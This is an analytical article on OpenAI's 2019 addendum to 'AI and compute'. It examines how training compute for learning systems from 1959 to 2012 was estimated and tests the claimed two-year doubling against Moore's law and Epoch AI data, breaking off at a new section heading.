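# OpenAI's 2019 addendum on the computing power used to train AI systems before 2012

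## What the 2018 analysis and the 2019 addendum said

"Compute used in older headline results" is a short addendum that OpenAI added in November 2019 to its 2018 analysis, *AI and compute*. The 2018 analysis tracked the computation used to train the most demanding AI systems from 2012 onward and found that it doubled every 3.4 months. The addendum extended the record back to 1959. Its four authors concluded that before 2012 the computation used to train well-known learning systems had doubled about every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, and that growth then became much faster.

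### The units and the yardstick

AI researchers call computing power "compute". A learning system starts as a large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs examples through the system many times and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve its answers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes for one model. It doesn't measure the machine's speed or include the operations needed to use the finished model. One operation, an addition or a multiplication, is a FLOP.

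OpenAI plotted its results in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second. That is 8.64 × 10^19 floating-point operations (FLOP), which OpenAI rounds to 10^20. Like the kilowatt-hour, the unit multiplies a rate by a time. OpenAI tried to count the operations that machines actually performed, which are usually far fewer than the theoretical peak advertised by their makers would allow.

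The doubling time of a steadily growing quantity is the time it takes to double. If the quantity grows by a factor R over T months, it doubles log₂R times, so its doubling time is T/log₂R months. Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in the quantity over decades.

Moore's law is the usual standard of comparison. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noted that the number of components on an integrated circuit was doubling every year, and he projected that this would continue for at least ten more years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years, or growth of 41% a year. The name now refers to this revised version. Strictly, the law describes the number of transistors on a chip. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022)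 points out that people often use the name more loosely for a two-year doubling in computing performance.

### The 2018 analysis

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and compute* on OpenAI's blog on 16 May 2018. They plotted the training compute of 15 systems. The earliest was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and the latest was AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind. Each system had to be relatively well known, have used a lot of compute for its time, and have enough published detail for an estimate. Amodei and Hernandez either counted the operations in a model's design or worked from hardware and running time, and they aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

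Amodei and Hernandez's headline finding was a 300,000-fold rise in training compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. OpenAI put AlexNet at about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. According to iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*, AlphaGo Zero took around 1,800, which is about 310,000 times as much. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings, which take 62 months at 3.4 months each. That is a little over five years, about the time between the two systems. The same rate works out to a factor of 11.5 a year, which they gave as "roughly a factor of 10".

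Amodei and Hernandez named three things that drive AI forward: better algorithms, more data and more compute. Compute is easy to quantify, while the other two are hard to track. They chose to count the total compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because they argued that this total was the number "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". Owning more chips does not by itself produce a bigger training run, because a developer has to get the chips to work on the same model at once, and for years there were tight limits on how far this could be done.

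The measure doesn't account for improvements in algorithms. *AI and efficiency*, a later companion piece from OpenAI, compares the needed correction to adjusting money for inflation, since a given amount of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012. In one of its examples, the Transformer surpassed a translation model from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute. A count of operations therefore measures a model's abilities only indirectly. The chart also doesn't represent AI research in general, because Amodei and Hernandez selected systems that used a lot of compute. They separately listed important results that needed little, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero in the same year.

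Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group Fast.ai made a sharper complaint in comments collected by Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018). He thought the usual reading was "totally backwards". Researchers like big machines and will use whatever they can get, so in his view the chart showed only that more resources had become available to them. This is a fair point, and nothing in the 2018 data refutes it. The chart records how much compute people used, not how much they needed, and press accounts conflated the two.

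Amodei and Hernandez were cautious about the future but leaned toward expecting the trend to continue. New chips were on the way, and companies already owned large fleets of hardware for running finished models and could use some of it for training. The largest training runs used equipment that cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". Those limits were perhaps closer than that sounds, because if a $5 million system grows tenfold a year and hardware gets no cheaper, its cost reaches a trillion dollars in a little over five years. Cheaper chips would delay this, though not indefinitely, and the forecast was in any case only for "several more years".

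### The addendum

The 2018 chart began with AlexNet, so it could not show whether fast growth was new. Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever (one of AlexNet's three creators) took up that question in the addendum. They placed it at the end of the original post, which still carries its 2018 date. Sevilla and colleagues count ten older papers in the addendum, although the enlarged chart has eleven labels to the left of AlexNet. The series starts with the perceptron, an early neural network that the addendum dates to 1959. The addendum left the 15 modern systems unchanged. Karen Hao noticed this in her MIT Technology Review article on the update, *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times* (Hao 2019), and listed the language models BERT and GPT-2 among the recent systems missing from the chart.

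The addendum's central claim is that the history falls into two eras. From 1959 to 2012, results "roughly track Moore's law", with compute doubling about every two years. In the modern era, from 2012 on, it doubles every 3.4 months. The four authors said it was difficult to draw a strong conclusion about the cause from the data alone, and suggested a mix of what hardware allowed and what people were willing to spend. They also said that their estimates for systems before 2012 were rougher than the later ones, and that they aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

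OpenAI also reported that the booms and busts usually described in histories of AI, including the "AI winters" when funding and interest dried up, had only a small effect on the compute used for training. According to a footnote, the analysis covers only the compute used to train models, and so leaves out expert systems, programs built on hand-written rules, which "attracted substantial investment in the first era". A boom and bust in expert systems would therefore not appear on the chart. The chart also has only about ten points spread over half a century, so a dip of several years could easily fall between two of them.

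The authors called themselves "very uncertain" about what would come next, but added that it was hard to be confident the rapid growth would stop. *The post-exponential era of AI and Moore's Law* (2019), a column that appeared within days, took the same figures as proof that the growth could not go on and that AI progress would soon level off. Growth in the largest training runs did stall for a while. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A 3.4-month doubling would have meant a rise of several hundredfold between the two. Growth later resumed, and Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts it at a factor of four to five a year, a doubling every five to six months. OpenAI was right not to assume that growth would stop, but the 3.4-month doubling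 it published did not last.

The addendum ends by recommending that policymakers consider increasing funding for academic research into AI, since some kinds of AI research were becoming more computationally intensive and therefore more expensive. OpenAI had already argued for this in testimony to Congress that year. In a response to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, it had also proposed dedicated computing clusters on which academia and industry could jointly benchmark AI systems and assess their safety.

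The two-era picture supports this advice more strongly than the 2018 chart could, although the authors did not explain why. If a dollar buys twice as much computing speed every two years, and the compute behind headline results also doubles every two years, each new result costs about as much as the last, and a university laboratory on a flat budget can keep up indefinitely. If that compute instead doubles every 3.4 months, the cost of a headline result rises about eightfold every year, faster than any academic budget grows. Hao reported the recommendation alongside a warning from researchers at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, that rising costs were pushing AI research out of universities and into private companies.

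### The change of yardstick

The post's comparison with Moore's law has changed since May 2018. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), a note published the day after the post, preserves the original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, against 18 months for Moore's law. Synced and iTnews reported the same doubling times. The post also said that an 18-month doubling would have yielded only a 12-fold increase over the period. The current text gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, against two years for Moore's law, and a 7-fold increase.

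OpenAI marked the revision with a correction footnote directly after the two-year figure. The new numbers were there by 10 November 2019, the date of *The post-exponential era of AI and Moore's Law*, which quotes them and says OpenAI's update came out "earlier this week". OpenAI most likely published the correction and the addendum together, though it may have made the correction earlier.

The change from 3.5 to 3.4 months only corrects the rounding, since the original chart's caption already gave the fitted value as 3.43 months. The change from 18 months to two years is substantive. The 18-month figure is a common misquotation of Moore that goes back to his Intel colleague David House, who reasoned in 1975 that if transistor counts doubled every two years, chip performance would double about every 18 months. Three different doubling times are therefore attributed to Moore, and they give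 very different results over long periods. The table shows the growth each one implies over 65 months, the window that best fits OpenAI's 12-fold and 7-fold figures, and over the 53 years of the first era.

| Version | Doubling time | Growth over 65 months | Growth over 53 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | 12 months | 43-fold | 9 × 10^15-fold |
| House, 1975 | 18 months | 12-fold | 43 billion-fold |
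| Moore, 1975 | 24 months | 7-fold | 95 million-fold |

For the modern era, it hardly matters whether Moore's law is taken to mean doubling every 18 months or every two years. Training compute rose 300,000-fold, far more than the 12-fold or 7-fold rise those rates would give, so the 2018 post would have made its point with either. The choice matters for the first era because the claim there is that compute kept pace with Moore's law. Training compute that doubled every two years from 1959 to 2012 would match the two-year version exactly but fall behind the 18-month version by a factor of about 450, far more than the tenfold uncertainty in any single old estimate. If OpenAI had kept the 18-month version it used originally, the same data would have supported a quite different conclusion, that training compute grew more slowly than Moore's law for half a century.

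Moore forecast a two-year doubling in 1975, so OpenAI was right to correct the figure. But that may not be the right rate to compare with training compute. Transistor counts matter here only because they make computers faster or cheaper, and House's 18-month figure was an estimate of how quickly performance would double. The addendum's chart is also ambiguous, because it labels the line through the first era "2-year doubling (Moore's Law)", which could mean either a rate OpenAI found in the data or a benchmark it drew over the data.

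Hao's article added another source of confusion. Her "seven times" is the ratio between the two doubling times, 24 months divided by 3.4 months, while OpenAI's 7-fold increase is how much a quantity that doubles every two years would have grown since 2012. The figures match by coincidence. With the older 18-month doubling time, the ratio would have been about five and the increase 12-fold.

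## How the compute of systems from 1959 to 2012 was estimated

The comparison with Moore's law depends on the accuracy of the estimates for the older systems, whichever version of the law is used. The eleven systems that OpenAI labelled on the addendum's chart are all neural networks, programs built from simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or "weights". Some labels are too brief to identify a paper with certainty, so a few of the dates and descriptions below are approximate.

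| Label on the chart | Year | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1959 | Learned to sort simple visual patterns |
| NETtalk | 1987 | Learned to pronounce written English |
| ALVINN | 1988 | Steered a vehicle along a road from camera images |
| TD-Gammon v2.1 | early 1990s | Learned backgammon by playing against itself |
| RNN for speech | 1990s | Applied a recurrent network, which carries information along a sequence, to speech |
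| LeNet-5 | 1998 | Read handwritten characters |
| BiLSTM for speech | 2005 | Identified the sounds in recorded speech, using what came before and after each one |
| Deep belief nets and layer-wise pretraining | 2006 | Learned one layer at a time, which made networks with many layers practical |
| Evolving LSTMs | late 2000s | Used simulated evolution to develop recurrent networks with a longer memory |
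| MLP-based network breaks MNIST record | 2010 | Set a record on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits |
| Human performance on MNIST and NORB | 2012 | Reached roughly human accuracy on MNIST and on NORB, a set of toy photographs |

The last label probably explains why Sevilla and colleagues count only ten papers from "the pre-2012 era". The label fits a paper that Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and Jürgen Schmidhuber released in February 2012, seven months before AlexNet. That would leave ten papers from before 2012 and one from 2012.

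### Two ways to estimate training compute

For the addendum, OpenAI reused the two methods of its 2018 analysis. The more accurate one is to count the operations in the model's design. When a network processes a training example, each connection multiplies its input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. That is one add-multiply, or two operations. This forward pass produces an answer. A backward pass then works out how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training on an example costs three times as much as a forward pass alone. The formula is:

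training compute = add-multiplies per forward pass × 2 × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

If a paper doesn't give enough detail for this, the alternative is to work from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Based on its own experience, OpenAI usually assumed 33% utilisation for graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many operations in parallel, and 17% for ordinary processors (CPUs).

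The two methods give similar results for AlexNet. One forward pass took 0.75 billion add-multiplies, and training made 90 passes through 1.2 million images. OpenAI gives the total as 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, although the rounded inputs multiply to 4.9 × 10^17. AlexNet's developers reported that training took between five and six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second. OpenAI assumed 5.5 days at 33% utilisation and got 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, 7% more than it got by counting operations.

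OpenAI published both calculations for four other modern systems, and the results differ by 9% to 41%. For Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from 2015, OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 50% instead of the usual 33%. At 33%, the hardware estimate would have been about half the operation count. Dario Amodei was the first author of the Deep Speech 2 paper, so he presumably had good grounds for the higher figure. All of these comparisons involve GPUs, so they don't test the 17% utilisation assumed for CPUs. The CPU assumption matters more for the first era, because few researchers trained networks on GPUs before about 2010.

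### LeNet-5 as an illustration

The addendum shows no calculations for its older points, so the following is an illustration of the method and not OpenAI's own working. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) described LeNet-5 as a network with about 340,000 connections. It has only about 60,000 separate weights, because it applies the same weights at many positions in the image. Each use still costs an add-multiply, so the number of connections is the one to use here. Training made 20 passes through 60,000 images:

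340,000 × 2 × 3 × 60,000 × 20 ≈ 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP

That is about 2.8 × 10^-8 petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI lists LeNet-5 at 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP, about 15% higher. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is right but is weak evidence for the method, since Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how it fills in its database, uses the same formula.

The hardware method gives an estimate for LeNet-5 about six times higher than the operation count. LeCun and colleagues reported that training took two to three days on a single 200 MHz R10000 processor, which could complete at most two floating-point operations per cycle, or 4 × 10^8 a second. At 17% utilisation, two and a half days comes to about 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP. The two estimates would agree only if utilisation had been about 3%. They differ this much even though LeNet-5 is one of the better documented systems on the list.

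### Why the older estimates are rougher

OpenAI said it estimated the compute of pre-2012 systems only to within an order of magnitude, instead of its usual factor of two or three, because computer designs varied more in the past and many papers left out details of the computing set-up. Where possible, its researchers rebuilt the old models and had a program count the operations. This gives a reliable figure for the forward pass, but it can't supply the number of training examples or passes through the data if the paper omitted them. OpenAI had also confirmed its estimates for most of the modern systems with the original researchers, but it doesn't mention in the addendum doing so for the older ones.

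The factor of three in the formula is correct only if every forward pass leads to a backward pass, which isn't true of every system on the chart. OpenAI did not discuss this problem. TD-Gammon chose each move by scoring every position it could legally reach, typically about 20, and then adjusted its weights once. Including that scoring makes the total about seven times larger than the formula gives. OpenAI's calculation for DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, counts only the adjustments and leaves out the play. Unlike with TD-Gammon, this omission hardly changes the total, because each adjustment used 32 examples. Simulated evolution is even harder to fit to the formula, since it tests many candidate networks and may not use backward passes at all.

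OpenAI ignored ensembles, which are groups of networks whose answers researchers combine. If the last label on the list refers to the February 2012 paper, the MNIST result came from an ensemble of 35 networks, and counting all of them rather than one would greatly increase the estimate of its training compute.

An error of a factor of ten equals about six and a half years of growth when compute doubles every two years. At OpenAI's faster rate for the period after 2012, an error of a factor of three equals only about five months of growth. The first era lasts 53 years, so larger errors are tolerable unless they fall on the few points at either end. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for errors of only a factor of two in either direction for every system in their dataset, which seems optimistic for the oldest ones, from the 1950s. Epoch AI now uses three confidence labels, for estimates within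 a factor of 3, 10 or about 30, and OpenAI's target for its older systems matches the middle one.

### The two perceptrons

The chart's first point, the perceptron, is its most uncertain. Epoch AI lists two perceptrons from the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, where the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the idea. It estimates that training took 6.9 × 10^5 FLOP for the Mark I, which it dates to 1957, and 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP, about a thousand times as much, for a perceptron from 1960. The two estimates are for different training runs. Rosenblatt used the name for a family of designs, some of which he simulated on a computer, so "the perceptron" could refer to more than one experiment.

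It is unclear which operations the lower figure includes. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, describes the Mark I as having 1,000 artificial neurons and learning from six data points to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, using about 700,000 operations. If each neuron had one adjustable weight, the standard formula would give only 36,000 operations for one pass through the six examples. Reaching 700,000 requires assuming about 19 passes or counting the fixed wiring as well. The Mark I was also an analogue machine that stored its weights as the positions of motor-driven dials. It did no digital addition or multiplication, so any operation count describes equivalent work on a later kind of computer.

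Epoch's table gives only a total for the 1960 perceptron. A larger network, more examples or longer training could each account for part of the gap.

The addendum doesn't state which experiment OpenAI used, but the first point on its chart was probably near Epoch's figure for the Mark I. The lowest mark on the chart's vertical axis is 10^-14 petaflop/s-days, or about 860,000 FLOP, which is close to that figure. A perceptron at 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP would be nearly three orders of magnitude higher, and the axis would not have needed to go so low. The choice of experiment also affects the slope of any line through the data.

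Epoch AI's figures may be similar to OpenAI's because they are not independent, which is clearly the case for some systems after 2012. OpenAI's 2018 post listed six results that used modest amounts of compute, and for four of them Epoch's number is OpenAI's, converted to FLOP and rounded. For example, OpenAI put generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method for producing images, at less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days, which converts to the 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP in Epoch's table. Three of OpenAI's four numbers were only upper limits, so a fresh count of the operations would be very unlikely to give the same numbers.

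We can't make the same comparison for the older systems, because the addendum printed no values for them. But readers can estimate values from its chart, and Sevilla and colleagues, whose dataset became Epoch's, included "previous datasets" among their sources. Epoch may well have taken its Mark I figure from OpenAI's chart. If so, the two datasets' agreement about where the series begins is not evidence that either is right. Epoch's larger dataset is still a useful test of OpenAI's conclusion, mainly because it includes many systems that OpenAI left out.

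### What the sample leaves out

Some of the omissions follow from the decision to measure training compute. Expert systems, which the addendum's footnote excludes, had no training to count. Chess machines that relied on search are missing for a similar reason. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special-purpose chips to examine enormous numbers of positions during play, which doesn't count as training. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the database's guide to which models qualify, also requires a model to have a learning component. Deep Blue appears in Epoch's table, but without a figure for training compute. A chart of all the computing used for AI would have to include such machines and might look quite different.

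The older systems in OpenAI's sample are all neural networks, although OpenAI described its subject as "learning systems". Its chart has no statistical language models, which also learn from data. The simplest kind counts how often sequences of words occur in a large body of text and uses the counts to predict the next word. This counting is a form of training, and one can estimate how many operations it takes. Epoch estimates that two statistical language models Google published in 2007 took more compute to train than AlexNet. The chart also has no support vector machines or decision trees, two other learning methods that were popular before 2012.

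The addendum followed the methodology of OpenAI's 2018 post, which required systems to have used a lot of compute for their time. By Epoch AI's figures, several of the addendum's first-era systems don't meet that requirement. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program used about 600 times as much compute as the Mark I perceptron, and a University of Montreal neural language model from 2000 used over 2,000 times as much as LeNet-5 had two years earlier. OpenAI seems to have chosen its older systems mostly because they became famous, often for their influence on later neural networks. That is a reasonable way to choose "headline results", but it doesn't show how much compute the most demanding systems of the time used.

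Larger datasets only partly correct this. Epoch AI describes its coverage before 2010 as "quite sparse", with 215 models, against 3,306 from later years. Epoch found the older models mainly in textbooks and reviews. Those sources also tend to cover work that later researchers considered important, so a system that used a lot of compute but had little influence could easily be missing from both Epoch's data and OpenAI's.

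## Whether compute doubled every two years from 1959 to 2012

OpenAI's two-year doubling is an average over 53 years. Larger datasets give almost the same average but show very uneven growth. The most demanding systems used about as much compute in 1986 as in 1960, and over the next two decades their compute grew much faster than Moore's law.

### What keeping pace with Moore's law implies

The compute behind a result is the product of four things:

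training compute = spending on hardware × price-performance × utilisation × training time

Spending here means the price of the machines, adjusted for inflation, and price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar buys. Multiplying the two gives the peak speed of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* similarly divides recent growth into larger clusters, longer training and better hardware.

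If price-performance and training compute both double every two years, spending per result stays flat, unless researchers run their machines for longer or use them more efficiently. OpenAI could easily have missed a change in efficiency, because when it estimated compute from the hardware, it usually assumed 17% utilisation for CPUs of any age.

Estimates of how fast price-performance grew differ. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that the computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, which is a doubling every two years, the rate the addendum's comparison requires. The economist William Nordhaus found faster growth in *The Progress of Computing* (2001): 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, or a doubling every 19 months.

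No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus had to use different measures for different periods. In the published version of his study, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he used addition speed for the earliest machines, then a formula that also included features such as memory for machines up to about 1975, and benchmark programs after that. His long-run rate of 55% is therefore less exact than it sounds.

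The pace also changed over time. Moravec thought the doubling time for computer performance fell to 18 months in the 1980s and to about 12 months by the late 1990s. In *Trends in the cost of computing*, AI Impacts interprets Nordhaus's figures as a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, or a doubling every 14 months. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* argues more generally that hardware performance has improved faster than exponentially over long periods. For the years after Nordhaus's data end, Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s, after the addendum's first era ended.

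These differences have large effects over half a century. At Nordhaus's average rate, price-performance would have risen about 12 billion-fold in 53 years, while compute that doubled every two years rose 95 million-fold. Real spending per result would then have fallen by a factor of about 130, if training time and utilisation stayed the same. At Moravec's two-year rate, it would not have fallen. So even if OpenAI's two-year figure is exactly right, we can't determine from it whether researchers spent less on each result over time.

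### The retest with 19 systems

The main check on the two-year figure comes from Sevilla and colleagues, who assembled a dataset of 123 "milestone" systems. Each system had to learn from data, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed over 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important technical advance or use in a notable setting. The researchers used their own judgement for papers from 2020 onward, which had had little time to gather citations.

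Nineteen of these systems date from 1952 to 2009. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the systems' training compute and got a doubling time of 21.3 months, with a 95% interval of 17.0 to 29.3 months. To get the interval, they refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data, varying each compute estimate within its factor-of-two margin of error. A second table in the paper gives a slightly wider interval, 16.2 to 31.3 months, for what appears to be the same fit. Extending the period to 2011 adds seven systems and shortens the doubling time to 19.6 months.

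They also ran the regression on record-setting systems alone, those that used more compute than any earlier system in the dataset. There were ten before 2010, and their compute doubled every 19.9 months. Sevilla and colleagues caution against relying on such fits, because a few projects that used unusually large amounts of compute can largely determine the result.

All of these results are compatible with OpenAI's "about two years", but the interval is wide. A 17-month doubling time would multiply compute by about 180 billion over 53 years, while a 29.3-month doubling time would multiply it by only about 3.4 million. If price-performance improved at Nordhaus's rate, and training time and utilisation again stayed constant, real spending per result would have risen 15-fold in the first case and fallen 3,600-fold in the second.

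The retest is also not fully independent of the addendum. Sevilla and colleagues cite papers that appear to match nine of the eleven older systems on OpenAI's chart, including seven from before 2010. Those seven could make up over a third of the 19 points.

The line has an R² of 0.77, so it accounts for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. This isn't strong evidence of steady growth, because the fitted line rises almost ten orders of magnitude. When a quantity rises that much, a straight line will usually account for most of the variation even if the growth came in bursts.

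Two later papers contain mistakes in these figures. Sevilla and colleagues' summary of earlier work dates the addendum's two-year trend to 1959 to 2018, although their own text correctly has it ending in 2012. They also give their own estimate of the doubling time as roughly 20 months in the abstract and 18 months in the conclusion. A chart caption in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as the addendum, gives the doubling time before 2010 as "1.8 months". This must mean 1.8 years, or about 21.6 months, since the caption compares it with a two-year doubling in price-performance.

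### Whether growth was steady

OpenAI's chart has no labelled system between the perceptron in 1959 and NETtalk in 1987, so for more than half of the first era, the line for two-year doubling just connects those two points. Epoch AI's current table has enough systems to test what happened in those years. The doubling times below come from simple arithmetic on Epoch's compute figures and dates and are not results that Epoch has published.

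| From | To | Growth in compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I perceptron, 1957 | NETtalk, 1987 | 41,000-fold | 24 months |
| Perceptron, 1960 | NETtalk, 1987 | 39-fold | 62 months |
| NETtalk, 1987 | LeNet-5, 1998 | 100-fold | 21 months |
| NETtalk, 1987 | TD-Gammon, 1992 | 640-fold | 6 months |
| Back-propagation network, 1986 | Google language model, 2007 | 2 billion-fold | 8 months |

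The doubling time over the long gap depends almost entirely on which perceptron we start from. Compute doubled every 24 months if we start from the Mark I, or every 22 months if we date that machine to 1959, as the addendum does. It doubled only about every five years if we start from the 1960 perceptron, which has a much higher compute estimate. OpenAI probably chose the lower estimate, and that choice alone is enough to put the first 28 years of its chart on the Moore's law line.

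The lower estimate is a poor guide to what the most demanding systems used at the time. By Epoch's figures, Pandemonium, a program that learned to read Morse code, used 6.0 × 10^8 FLOP in 1959, and the 1960 perceptron used 7.2 × 10^8. No system with a compute estimate exceeded the perceptron's figure for the next 27 years. The closest was one of the networks that introduced back-propagation, the now-standard method for training networks with several layers, which used 6.7 × 10^8 FLOP in October 1986. If compute had followed Moore's law from 1960, the record by then would have been nearly 10,000 times higher.

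The record then rose very quickly. NETtalk took 2.8 × 10^10 FLOP in 1987, TD-Gammon 1.8 × 10^13 in 1992 and the University of Montreal's neural language model 6.3 × 10^15 in 2000. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google, June 2007) describes the language model with the highest value before 2012. Epoch estimates that it took 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP on 1,500 processors, about three times AlexNet's compute. A smaller model from the same work took 7.7 × 10^17 FLOP on 400 processors.

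A computer counting word sequences spends much of its time storing and looking up counts rather than doing arithmetic, so the totals for Google's models are hard to compare with those for neural networks. Growth is still fast without Google's models. The highest value up to the end of 2010 is then 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP, for a neural language model from Johns Hopkins University, and the doubling time from 1986 is only 11 months. Sevilla and colleagues don't cite the Google paper, so their trend for record-setting models probably leaves Google's models out.

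OpenAI's selection of famous systems also hides this growth. From NETtalk to LeNet-5, compute doubled every 21 months, close to the addendum's rate. But LeNet-5 used only a modest amount of compute for a 1998 system. TD-Gammon, also on OpenAI's chart, had used about six times as much six years earlier.

Comparing records has a weakness, since one unusually large project can set a record that stands for years. Fitting a line to every listed system avoids this. The 61 values in Epoch's table from 1957 to 2009, with no outliers removed, give a doubling time of 21 months, which matches Sevilla and colleagues' result from 19 systems. When the same values are split just before NETtalk, the doubling time is about five years for the 14 earlier systems and 15 months for the 47 later ones. Without Google's two models, the later figure is 17 months.

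The early figure is much weaker than the later one. Epoch lists 20 systems between the 1960 perceptron and the end of 1986, and ten of them have no compute estimate. No system between late 1966 and 1975 has one, so a large training run in those years could be missing. The available estimates are also widely scattered. Adding one more system shortens the early doubling time from five years to three. That system is Theseus, a mechanical mouse from 1950 that learned its way through a maze with what Epoch counts as 40 operations. With Theseus included, a steady two-year doubling before 1987 is within the margin of error.

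The later figure is more certain. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 12 to 21 months, which excludes a two-year doubling, although the estimates for individual systems are uncertain and Epoch's selection of systems is far from random. The figure is also close to the 14-month doubling in price-performance that AI Impacts derived for the 1980s and 1990s. Typical systems after 1987 therefore fit quite well with the idea that spending stayed roughly constant and compute grew about as fast as hardware got cheaper. That idea doesn't fit the record-setting systems, whose compute grew faster, and it probably doesn't fit the decades before 1987.

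### Moravec's "False Start" and the AI winters

A footnote in OpenAI's addendum recommends the "False Start" section of Moravec's article as a "vivid account" of computing in AI. OpenAI attached the footnote to its suggestion that the trend reflected both hardware limits and willingness to spend. Moravec's account supports that suggestion, but it also describes a long standstill, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth doubling every two years.

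According to Moravec, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions a second. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. In the 1960s they used medium-sized machines costing a few million dollars. Military funding fell sharply in the 1970s, and for almost the whole decade researchers used ageing PDP-10 computers that ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought Vax computers for $100,000 each, and by the middle of the decade individual researchers had $10,000 workstations. Both ran at about 1 MIPS. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer could match them.

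Price-performance rose sharply, but spending per machine fell just as fast, so speed stayed the same. Moravec wrote that after 1990 machines could hardly get any cheaper, and the power available to individual programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of his chart, extends the rise to 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec meant the speed of the typical researcher's computer or of the fastest one any AI researcher could use. If he meant the fastest, he needed to give evidence, because some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, which had thousands of processors, before 1990. Moravec replied that several AI laboratories had been given these machines but hardly used them. He had tried to run a robot program on one in 1992 and got at most about 40 MIPS, compared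 with 20 on his desktop workstation. He agreed that a few areas, such as computer chess, had access to supercomputers. His figure of 1 MIPS therefore fairly describes ordinary AI research but is not an upper limit for the whole field. Anders Sandberg added in the same exchange that MIPS is a crude measure because it depends heavily on the benchmark and the type of processor.

More fundamentally, Moravec's history can't refute OpenAI's trend because it describes the speed of machines, and training compute also depends on how long they run. If each instruction performed one arithmetic operation, a 1-MIPS computer would have needed 12 minutes for the 1960 perceptron's training and about eight hours for NETtalk's. An operation often took several instructions in practice, but researchers could still have achieved this 39-fold increase in training compute on machines of the same speed by running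 them longer. Longer runs became easier once researchers had their own workstations instead of sharing a machine. At one operation per instruction, a month of continuous running would have allowed about 2.6 × 10^12 operations, thousands of times more than any estimate in Epoch's table for systems before 1987.

Slow hardware therefore can't fully explain why the record stood for so long. Researchers also needed a reason to train for longer, and back-propagation gave them one in 1986. Moravec blamed habit as well as a lack of money. In his reply to Hanson, he said that John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, and others had not believed more computing power was necessary, and had passed this view on to generations of students.

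OpenAI wrote that "it seems" AI winters had only a small effect on the compute used to train models. This claim covers only learning systems, whereas most of the research Moravec described involved hand-written programs. OpenAI's chart could not have shown an effect from the first AI winter, usually dated to the mid-1970s, because that winter falls entirely within the chart's 28-year gap. Epoch's table is little help because it has no compute estimates for most of those years. The record did not rise in the 1970s, but it had not risen in the better-funded 1960s either, so the lack of growth can't be attributed to the winter alone.

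The evidence is much better for the second winter, which began in the late 1980s and hit expert systems hardest, and it supports OpenAI. By Epoch's figures, the record for training compute rose more than 600-fold between 1987 and 1992, one of the fastest rises in the first era.

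## The break around 2012 and how the addendum explained it

In the addendum, OpenAI explained the two eras in one sentence, calling the trend "probably due to a combination" of limits on usable compute and willingness to spend on larger experiments. The 2018 post contains most of the argument that the addendum leaves out, and later data can be used to test both the explanation and the size of the break.

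### Usable compute and willingness to spend

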